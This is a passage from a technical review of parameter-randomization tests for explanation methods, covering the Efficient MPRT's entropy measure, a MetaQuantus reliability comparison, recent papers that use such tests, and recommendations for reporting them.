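even if the remaining pixels are spread perfectly over the other 99 bins. The gap to the maximum then says more about the amount of black in the image than about the method.

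### Maps that change without changing the score

A histogram records how many pixels have each score but not where those pixels are. If the trained network's map highlights a bird in the middle of a photograph, and the random network's map highlights a patch of sky of the same size and brightness, the two histograms are identical and the score is zero, as it would be for a method that ignores the weights. SSIM and rank correlation would both detect the change.

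Reversing the sign of every score has no effect either, because it mirrors the histogram and leaves the entropy unchanged. Hedström and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure keeps the signs of the attributions, and the signs do affect which bin a pixel falls into. But if randomization turns all the evidence for a class into evidence against it by flipping every sign, the map still scores zero.

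The three-pixel network from earlier sections shows both problems. Gradient × input gives $(2, 1, 0)$ for the trained network and $(-0.47, 0.58, -0.05)$ once both layers are random. With 100 bins, the three values fall into three different bins each time, so the entropy is $\log 3$ before and after, and the Efficient MPRT score is zero. Yet the first pixel has gone from being the main evidence for the class to being the main evidence against it. Three pixels are far too few for a 100-bin histogram, and on a real photograph the entropy will usually change at least a little, but that change may be unrelated to how much the map has changed.

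### Should the entropy rise at all?

The Efficient MPRT assumes that a correct map of a random network is more complex than a correct map of a trained one. The constant maps that LIME and KernelSHAP returned for a fully random ResNet-50 in *Playing the network backward* are one counterexample. All the pixels of a constant map fall in one bin, so its entropy is zero and its Efficient MPRT score would be −1, the lowest possible, even though the map correctly shows that the network didn't respond to any part of the image.

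The network's uncertainty can also change without changing the complexity of the map. Suppose a random network with two classes gives them scores of 0.1 and −0.1. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, with an entropy of 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1. If we multiply the output layer's weights and biases by 100, the scores become 10 and −10 and the entropy drops to almost zero. The gradient map is only multiplied by 100, so its histogram entropy stays the same, provided the bins cover each map's own range, as they must for the measure to be independent of scale.

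Whether a random network looks uncertain depends partly on how large its random weights are, and its uncertainty can change completely while the entropy of the explanation stays the same. Hedström and colleagues plotted the entropy of the model's output alongside that of the explanation and found that no attribution method reproduced the complexity of the output. They attribute this to a gap between a network with millions of parameters and the much simpler functions that explain it. A simpler account is that the output's entropy measures spread over classes, while the explanation's entropy measures spread over score values.

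### Extreme pixels and unequal starting points

Because the bins cover a map's own range, the map's most extreme pixels determine their width. Binder and colleagues had objected to a similar dependence when maps are scaled by their most extreme pixel. In the map of normal draws with an entropy of 3.9, nearly all scores lie between −4 and 4. Raising one of its 50,176 scores to 50 makes the bins more than six times as wide, so the other scores fall into fewer bins and the entropy drops to about 2.0. If only the random network's map has such a pixel, the Efficient MPRT score is −0.48.

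Methods also differ in how far their entropy can rise. Because the entropy after randomization is at most $\log B$, the score can't exceed

$$\frac{\log B}{\xi(e)} - 1$$

With 100 bins, a method whose trained map has an entropy of 1 can score as much as 3.6, while one that starts at 3.5 can score at most 0.32. Dividing by the starting entropy therefore favors methods whose trained maps are mostly empty, although it does express the rise as a proportion, and Hedström and colleagues argue that it makes methods more comparable. The score should also depend on the size of the object in the photograph, which they mention as a possible source of variation, because a small object leaves more of the map near zero and more room for the entropy to rise.

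This may be part of the reason why Guided Backpropagation did so well. Nie and colleagues showed that it recovers only part of the photograph with trained filters but nearly all of it with random ones. The trained map is mostly blank and the random one contains the photograph's full range of shades, so the random map's histogram should be much wider. If so, Guided Backpropagation gained its higher rank because its map became a better copy of the input, whereas the test is supposed to detect a loss of information. The plain gradient is grainy from the start, so its entropy has less room to rise. Hedström and colleagues didn't examine why the ranks changed, so this is a conjecture, but comparing the entropies of the trained maps alone would do much to test it.

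### What the single comparison leaves out

Dropping the intermediate stages solves the problem of layer order but also removes all information about individual layers. Methods that nearly ignore the upper layers, such as LRP-z⁺, can therefore pass the test, although top-down randomization would reveal this flaw.

Hedström and colleagues dropped the stages of randomization because their entropy curves varied considerably between tasks, which they thought would make it harder for a practitioner to judge a method from its curve. They suggest that the variation is partly due to skip connections. Dropping the stages makes sense for someone who wants a single number, but anyone who wants to know whether an explanation reflects what distinguishes one class from another needs them.

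The Efficient MPRT makes two separate changes. It drops the layer order and replaces the similarity measure with entropy. Only the switch to entropy causes the problems with position and sign. Comparing the trained and fully random networks by rank correlation instead would avoid the objections to partial randomization and still detect when an explanation map moves, but it would keep the bias toward noisy methods.

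### A test of the tests

Hedström and colleagues also compared the reliability of the original MPRT, the Smooth MPRT and the Efficient MPRT using MetaQuantus, a software library that several of them had built to evaluate evaluation metrics. MetaQuantus disturbs the experiment once slightly and once severely. A reliable metric should give nearly the same results after the slight disturbance and clearly different results after the severe one.

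In one half of the study, the disturbance was noise added to the images. In the other half, the team multiplied all the network's weights by random factors. Each half yields four numbers between 0 and 1:

| | Minor disturbance | Disruptive disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of a single attribution method | $\text{IAC}_{NR}$: high if the scores keep the same distribution | $\text{IAC}_{AR}$: high if the distribution changes |
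| Ranking of several methods | $\text{IEC}_{NR}$: high if the ranking stays the same | $\text{IEC}_{AR}$: high if the methods get lower ranks |

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired measurements differ systematically, supplies the first row. The overall score is the plain average,

$$\text{MC} = \tfrac14\left(\text{IAC}_{NR} + \text{IAC}_{AR} + \text{IEC}_{NR} + \text{IEC}_{AR}\right)$$

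which the team then averaged over the two halves. They did this for four groups of two to five attribution methods, chosen at random, on four combinations of dataset and network. That makes 16 settings, each with five perturbations and three repetitions.

The Efficient MPRT came first in nine of the 16 settings, the Smooth MPRT in seven, and the original test in none.

| Images and network | Efficient MPRT | Smooth MPRT | Original MPRT | First places |
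|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.63 | Efficient 3, Smooth 1 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 | Efficient 3, Smooth 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | Efficient 1, Smooth 3 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.60 | Efficient 2, Smooth 2 |

The Efficient MPRT has a clear lead on MNIST and a smaller one on Fashion MNIST. On ImageNet, it averages 0.625 over both networks, compared with 0.623 for the original test. Nearly all of its advantage therefore comes from a small network and 28 by 28 pixel images, which are much easier than those most people want attribution maps for.

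Each variant also scored below the original test in four settings. The Smooth MPRT did so with the same group of methods (Saliency, LRP-z⁺ and gradient × input) on all four combinations of dataset and network, although the difference on VGG-16 was only 0.001. The Efficient MPRT did so only with groups that contain Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and LRP-ε. The choice of attribution methods therefore seems to affect which test looks reliable. Hedström and colleagues cite the original MetaQuantus paper for the claim that this choice has limited impact on the average score, but the differences between the tests are small enough for a limited impact to matter.

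Most of the differences are also within the spread of the repetitions. In 28 of the 32 comparisons, the range of one standard deviation around the variant's score overlaps with the same range around the original's. The four exceptions are all on MNIST, three for the Efficient MPRT and one for the Smooth MPRT. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that some settings show no statistically significant difference and that no test comes close to a perfect score of 1.

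A useless test that always returned the same result would average about 0.5, with full marks for staying the same under minor disturbances and none for changing under disruptive ones. The 48 scores in the study range from 0.52 to 0.74, so some are barely better than that.

Even a perfect score would show only that a test responds consistently to disturbances. Histogram entropy could respond consistently without measuring whether an explanation is faithful, just as a scale that always adds two kilograms gives consistent but wrong weights.

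### Why the reliability study says nothing about layer order

MetaQuantus requires a single number for each image, but a layer-by-layer test produces a curve. Hedström and colleagues explain in the supplement that, for both the original MPRT and the Smooth MPRT, they therefore used only the correlation between the trained network's map and the fully random network's map. They expected this to improve both tests' scores.

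All three columns of the table compare a trained network with a fully random one, so the original MPRT and the Smooth MPRT have no layer order there. The original MPRT column therefore doesn't represent the 2018 procedure, which randomizes the network gradually from the top, and the Smooth MPRT column doesn't represent the bottom-up curves from the same paper. The columns differ in whether the test averages over noisy inputs and whether it measures correlation or entropy.

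This makes the comparison cleaner in one respect, because the advantage of the Efficient MPRT must come from the switch to entropy and not from dropping the intermediate stages. But the study provides no evidence that bottom-up randomization is more reliable than top-down, or that full randomization is more reliable than either. In their discussion, Hedström and colleagues present the two variants as answers to the problems of similarity measures and top-down order, then say that the experiments demonstrated better reliability. A reader could easily conclude that the study had also tested the change of order.

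### Comparing the change in the map with the change in the model

Neither averaging nor entropy helps with the problem that nobody knows how much a correct explanation should have changed.

The answer is clear only in extreme cases, such as a change of parameters that has no effect on the network at all. DFKI, a German research center for artificial intelligence, includes one in its online catalogue of explanation metrics, from a 2019 paper by Kindermans and colleagues. One adds a constant shift $s$ to every input and corrects the biases of the first layer to cancel it:

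$$W_1(x + s) + (b_1 - W_1 s) = W_1 x + b_1$$

Every activation in the network is the same as before. Any change in the explanation then counts against the method.

For the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2$ at $x = (2, 4)$, shifting the input by $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 5)$ and adding a bias of −2 leaves the output at 2 and the gradient at $(3, -1)$. Gradient × input changes from $(6, -4)$ to $(9, -5)$, so it fails the shift-invariance test. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also fails, but it passes if the baseline shifts with the input. In a randomization test, the same sensitivity would count in the method's favor, because the map changed when the parameters did.

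Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, compares the two kinds of change directly. Instead of replacing weights with random ones, he sets groups of them to zero, one layer at a time. In a convolutional layer, each group holds the weights that produce one output channel. For every random mask $M_i$, which keeps some groups and removes others, he records the change in the network's confidence, $\Delta P_i$, and the rank correlation between the original map $e$ and the new map $e_i$. Each group $k$ then gets two scores:

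$$S^{\text{pred}}_k = \sum_i (1 - \Delta P_i)\, M_{i,k}, \qquad S^{\text{expl}}_k = \sum_i \rho_S(e, e_i)\, M_{i,k}$$

A group's first score is high if keeping the group tends to preserve the prediction, and its second is high if keeping the group tends to preserve the explanation. The rank correlation between the two lists of scores shows whether the prediction and the explanation depend on the same groups. Tan averages this correlation over the layers.

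Take a layer with three channels and three masks, each of which removes one channel. Suppose the confidence falls by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the maps have rank correlations of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 with the original map.

| Channel | Confidence lost without it | Map correlation without it | Prediction score | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 | 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 |
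| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 |

Both scores rank the first channel highest and the second lowest, so the consistency is 1. If a method ignored this layer, its map would never change and the three explanation scores would be equal, with no ranking to match that of the predictions. A method that returned noise would also score poorly, because its correlations would be near zero whichever channel was missing. The measure can penalize both kinds of method separately for each layer.

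Tan applied it to six attribution methods on MNIST, small color photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs, using 10,000 masks per layer and 100 test images. For one MNIST image, the prediction depended most on channels 1, 3 and 16 of the first layer's 16 channels. The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and LRP were all highly sensitive to the same three channels. This fits the finding by Nie and colleagues that the lower convolutional layers shape the Guided Backpropagation map, though one image and one layer are weak evidence.

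The drawback is again the amount of computation. For a network with four layers that have weights, using 10,000 masks per layer requires 40,000 new explanations for one image, whereas the Efficient MPRT needs two. Confidence, like accuracy, is an imperfect guide to how much a map should change.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), including three of the four people who developed the Efficient MPRT, take a similar direction in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*. Their criterion, Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, assesses how well an explanation's behavior aligns with the model's under perturbation, and is meant to replace a collection of separate perturbation tests. They argue that existing tests overlook the geometry of what a model has learned. Both the model and the explanation method respond nonlinearly to changes, so equal steps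 in the weights or the input needn't produce equal steps in either. They use differential geometry to account for this and set no threshold for passing. Their benchmarks cover text and tables as well as images, and explanations written by language models as well as attribution maps.

Relating the two changes provides the standard of comparison that the Efficient MPRT lacks, but it doesn't show that a map highlights the right pixels. If someone scrambled the pixels of every map from a faithful attribution method in the same fixed way, the rank correlation between any two maps wouldn't change. The method would keep the same score on Tan's measure, even though its maps would be useless to anyone looking at them.

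## 2025 to 2026: which versions researchers run and what their results show

Recent papers often use the randomization test as a quick check on a new explanation method or tool, and each team chooses its own version. None of the tests described below randomizes from the bottom up, and several randomize the whole network at once instead of layer by layer.

### Top-down randomization of optimized maps

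Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimize an attribution map for the insertion test instead of computing the map in one backward pass. The insertion test adds pixels to a blank image in order of their scores and measures how quickly the prediction recovers. A filter called ClipGrad blocks updates that would move the network's activations further from their values on the original image. In one sentence of the main text, they report that "cascading" randomization, the 2018 name for the top-down order, confirms that the maps depend on learned weights.

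This result is almost certain because the search follows the network's gradients at every step, so different weights will almost always lead to a different map. Even the version without ClipGrad should pass the randomization test, although Zhang and McMillan show that its maps are misleading. For each image, they found the channels in a late layer that most supported the original prediction, removed enough of them to halve its probability, and repeated the insertion test. Maps from the version without ClipGrad kept 79 percent of their insertion score on VGG16 and 82 percent on ResNet-50, compared with 36 to 46 percent for the other methods.

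The unfiltered search had evidently reached the same prediction by another route through the network. It could make five convolutional networks assign the requested class to a completely black image more than 90 percent of the time. A randomization test can't detect this problem, because a map can depend heavily on the learned weights and still misrepresent how the network used them.

### A method that needs a top-down test

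Top-down randomization is more informative for the methods that *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) proposes. They split a trained ReLU network $f$ into two networks with non-negative weights, so that $f = g - h$, and build attribution maps from the gradients and activations of the two parts. Computing the gradients of $g$ and $h$ involves only non-negative matrices, and Sixt and colleagues had proved that long products of such matrices lose nearly all information from the upper layers.

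Zimmermann and Loho change these gradients for a different reason, which is that they grow very large in deep networks. They subtract a multiple $\alpha$ of the absolute weights. In a single layer, a weight $w$ then enters the gradient of $g$ as

$$\max(w, 0) - \alpha\,|w|$$

With $\alpha = 0$, a weight of 3 counts as 3 and a weight of −3 counts as 0, so all negative evidence is lost. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they count as 1.5 and −1.5, which is the original gradient at half strength. Zimmermann and Loho report results for their gradient-based methods on VGG16 with $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives 1.8 and −1.2, so negative weights count two thirds as much as positive ones.

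Sixt and colleagues found that LRP-β became insensitive to the upper layers when it weighted positive and negative contributions 2 to 1. The effect was weaker on VGG-16 at 5 to 4. A ratio of 3 to 2 lies between these, but the rules differ enough that the comparison is only a rough guide. A top-down run at several values of $\alpha$ would show how much information from the upper layers reaches the map. For SplitCAM, the variant that multiplies the gradients by activations, a bottom-up run would be a poor substitute because the activations change as soon as the first layer is randomized.

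Zimmermann and Loho score their maps with Quantus, an open-source library of metrics for evaluating explanations. Its randomization test lets users choose the layer order, but by default it randomizes layers independently and scores the results by Spearman rank correlation. A team that keeps the defaults therefore runs neither the top-down test of the 2018 paper nor the bottom-up test that Hedström and colleagues recommend. In a network with skip connections, independent randomization can also make a good method look insensitive to the learned parameters.

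### Ten layers chosen at random

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* uses none of the usual schemes. It resets the weights of ten randomly selected layers and scores the result as

$$\text{degradation} = 1 - |\rho(e, \hat e)|$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the maps before and after. The test uses 32 images of cats and dogs for each of three random seeds. Degradation was moderate to high across the attribution methods, which supports the modest conclusion that the maps depend on learned weights somewhere in the network.

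The design is less suited to comparing networks of different sizes, which is the subject of the paper. Ten layers are more than half of a ResNet-18 but only a tenth of a ResNet-101. If every layer is equally likely to be chosen, the output and bottom layers each have about a 56 percent chance of being randomized in the smaller network and a 10 percent chance in the larger one. A larger network could therefore show less degradation because more of it is still trained. Randomizing the same fraction of each network would be fairer, though it may still not damage them equally.

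The paper also compares a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet and concludes that pretraining makes explanations depend more on the learned weights. Differences in depth don't affect this comparison because both networks have the same number of layers.

The absolute value in the score keeps positive and negative correlations from canceling when the output weights are random, but it means a complete reversal of the map also scores as no change. For example, the three-pixel network with a random first layer reverses the order of the pixels, yet its degradation by rank correlation would be zero.

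The choice of photographs makes the test harder to pass than the paper suggests. The paper uses the pet images because explanations scored best on them, and argues that a method that fails on them will probably fail elsewhere. This is reasonable for a test of whether a map highlights the right region, but Yona and Greenfeld's objection to images with one obvious object applies to a randomization test, because the animal fills about 30 percent of a typical picture.

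### What counts as a low similarity

Full randomization gives a single number for each method, which means little without a comparison. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) provides useful reference values, though from a separate experiment. Its method, SEAMS, searches for a small mask of pixels that is enough to preserve a chosen output of the network. Because the masks can look like an edge detector's output, the team randomized every parameter of a trained network, reran the whole search on 100 ImageNet images and compared the masks.

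Besides Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, they report intersection over union (IoU), the area both masks select divided by the area at least one selects. The ranges in the table cover three outputs that a mask can preserve.

| Masks compared | Pearson | Cosine | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trained network (ViT-S/16), search repeated with other seeds | 0.84–0.87 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.56–0.62 |
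| Two trained networks, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.27–0.33 | 0.28–0.41 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Trained and fully random network | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The first row shows that chance variation in the search can't explain the low scores in the last row. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that SEAMS is not a fixed edge detector, and the numbers support that conclusion.

The second row makes the result harder to interpret. By Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, a random network's mask resembles the trained network's mask about as much as another well-trained network's mask does. Only the IoU is clearly lower, and that may be because the random network's mask is very small, not because the network relied on other parts of the image. SEAMS penalizes large masks, so if a random network's output hardly responds to the image, the search can shrink the mask to almost nothing without losing any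 accuracy, which would bring the IoU close to zero. Reporting the size of the random network's masks would show whether this happened.

### When the measure decides the verdict

Angelakis's *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the result of a randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. The model is a small vision transformer for medical images, with about 250,000 parameters. It divides an image into 196 patches and computes evidence for each class at every patch, so it produces its own attribution map with each prediction. Angelakis randomized all the parameters and compared this built-in map and five other attribution methods on 28 images, four from each of seven datasets.

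Top-10% overlap is the share of the highest-ranked patches that the two maps have in common, and unrelated rankings should score about 0.10. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the maps as probability distributions. It is zero for identical maps, so a high value means a large change.

| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 | 0.0102 |
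| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 | 0.0890 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.0373 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 | 0.0210 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 | 0.0000 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 | 0.0002 |

(The rollout methods trace attention through the transformer's layers. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the output changes.)

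By cosine similarity, the built-in map barely changed, so it would fail the test. By rank correlation and top-10% overlap, nothing of the original ranking survived, so it would pass. Angelakis trusts the second pair of measures here, and a short calculation shows why. For two maps with positive averages,

$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{1 + r\,v_A v_B}{\sqrt{(1 + v_A^2)(1 + v_B^2)}}$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation and $v$ is each map's standard deviation divided by its mean. If the scores vary by 20 percent around the mean and the maps are completely unrelated, $r$ is 0 and the cosine is still $1/1.04$, or 0.96. With a variation of 2 percent, it is 0.9996. All the scores in the built-in map are positive, so a high cosine may show only that both maps are fairly flat.

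In the same paper, Angelakis also compressed the trained networks to lower numerical precision and reports an average cosine of 0.99996 between the built-in maps before and after. This is weaker evidence that compression preserved the maps than it appears, because the cosine is still 0.963 after randomizing the whole network. The rank correlation of 0.994 for the same compressed networks is much better evidence.

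Angelakis describes Integrated Gradients as the most parameter-sensitive method "under all four measures", but this does not match the table. Integrated Gradients changed most by cosine and Jensen–Shannon divergence. If lower similarity counts as greater sensitivity, it was only fifth of six by rank correlation and top-10% overlap. If rank correlation is judged by distance from zero instead, it was third on that measure.

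The negative sign of the built-in map's rank correlation (−0.163) probably means little. The map's evidence is linear in the weights of its final layers, so random weights drawn symmetrically around zero make −0.163 and 0.163 about equally likely, as with signed gradient maps.

### Several random networks and the input itself

In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that explains the forecasts of graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a mesh covering the globe. The model they tested predicts the weather from about 4.8 million input values, arranged in 166 fields such as temperature at a given altitude and time. They randomized all its weights at once to get an overall picture rather than a layer-by-layer one. They used five sets of random weights and made four comparisons.

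| Maps compared | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Trained and random network | How much the explanation depends on training |
| Two random networks | How much similarity the architecture and input produce without training |
| Trained network and the input | Whether the explanation mostly copies the input |
| Random network and the input | How strongly the method copies the input without training |

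The second comparison provides a reference value that the 2018 test lacks. If a trained network's map resembled random maps as much as they resembled each other, training would have had no visible effect on it. For forecasts during Hurricane Laura in 2020, the trained network's Integrated Gradients maps always resembled the random maps less than the random maps resembled each other. Results were similar for 50 randomly chosen predictions, for 50 with especially large errors, and for gradient × input.

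The comparisons with the input address the old criticism that Integrated Gradients and gradient × input mostly reproduce the input. The spatial patterns of the Integrated Gradients maps were almost uncorrelated with the input. But when Lucatelli and colleagues ranked the 166 fields by total attribution, the ranking resembled one by the size of the input values. To check whether this was a fault, they removed one field at a time and measured the change in the forecast. The attributions predicted these changes better than the size of the inputs did, so part of the resemblance apparently reflected the fields' actual effect on the forecast.

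They used Pearson correlation for the maps because each prediction depends on a limited region of the globe, so most of the attributions are close to zero under any weights. These near-zero values would raise the rank correlation, just as black pixels do on MNIST. However, a single large value can dominate a Pearson correlation. If two maps of 100 entries share one value of 10 and all their other entries are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, their Pearson correlation is about 0.8.

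This could happen in the weather model, because a skip connection copies the target's most recent value straight to the output, whatever the weights are. Leaving out the entry for that value would remove the effect. Even if the entry stays in, comparing random networks with each other helps, because the shared entry should raise their similarity too.

### Random weights as a control for language models

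Researchers have also used random networks to test explanations of language models made with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as combinations of a few "latents", which researchers hope correspond to recognizable concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on both trained and random versions of the Pythia language models. They scored the latents with an automated procedure, in which another language model describes each latent and then tries to predict when it is active. The scores were often similar for the trained and random models, so a high score doesn't show that the latents represent something the model learned. The experiment follows the same logic as full randomization but compares quality scores instead of individual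 maps.

Heap and colleagues tested randomized models with trained embeddings and with random ones. Embeddings are the vectors into which a language model first converts each token, so keeping the trained ones leaves the bottom layer intact while everything above it is random. This is the last stage of a top-down run before full randomization. Trained embeddings already place related words near each other, and random layers above can preserve some of that structure, so interpretable latents in such a model may reflect something it learned. If the embeddings are random too, any remaining structure must come from the text or the architecture. The term "randomized transformer" can describe either version, so a study that uses it without further detail leaves unclear which one was tested.

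### What a report of the test should state

A description of a randomization test must first say which parameters were random at each stage, whether the randomization was cumulative, and from which end it started. "From the output toward the input" is clearer than "from the deepest layer". The description should also cover easily overlooked parameters such as biases, normalization variables and embeddings. It needs to give the distribution of the new weights and the number of draws, because a single random network can give an unusual result.

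The images matter as much as the weights, so researchers should report how many they used, whether the images usually show one object or several, and whether the explained class stayed fixed. They should also report how they scaled the maps, treated signs and measured similarity. If two sensible similarity measures disagree, as they did for qZACH-ViT, researchers should report both.

A similarity score also needs reference values. The most useful are the similarity between two random networks' maps and the similarity between each map and the input. For methods with a random component, such as SEAMS, a third useful reference is the similarity between repeated runs on the same trained network. Averages should be reported with a measure of spread. For layer-by-layer tests, reporting the whole curve is better than reporting the area under it, because the area doesn't show the stage at which the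 map changed.

Few papers have room for all this in the main text, but most of it fits into a few sentences. A team could write that it reset the weights, biases and normalization variables of a ResNet-50 block by block from the output to the input, using five draws from the library's default initialization. It could say that it explained the originally predicted class for 500 photographs with at least two objects, kept the signs of the attributions, and measured rank correlation. A plot of the curves and the reference values would let readers judge the result without relying on the word "passes".

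It would also help to report how the network itself changed at each stage, measured by hiding parts of the image as well as by accuracy.
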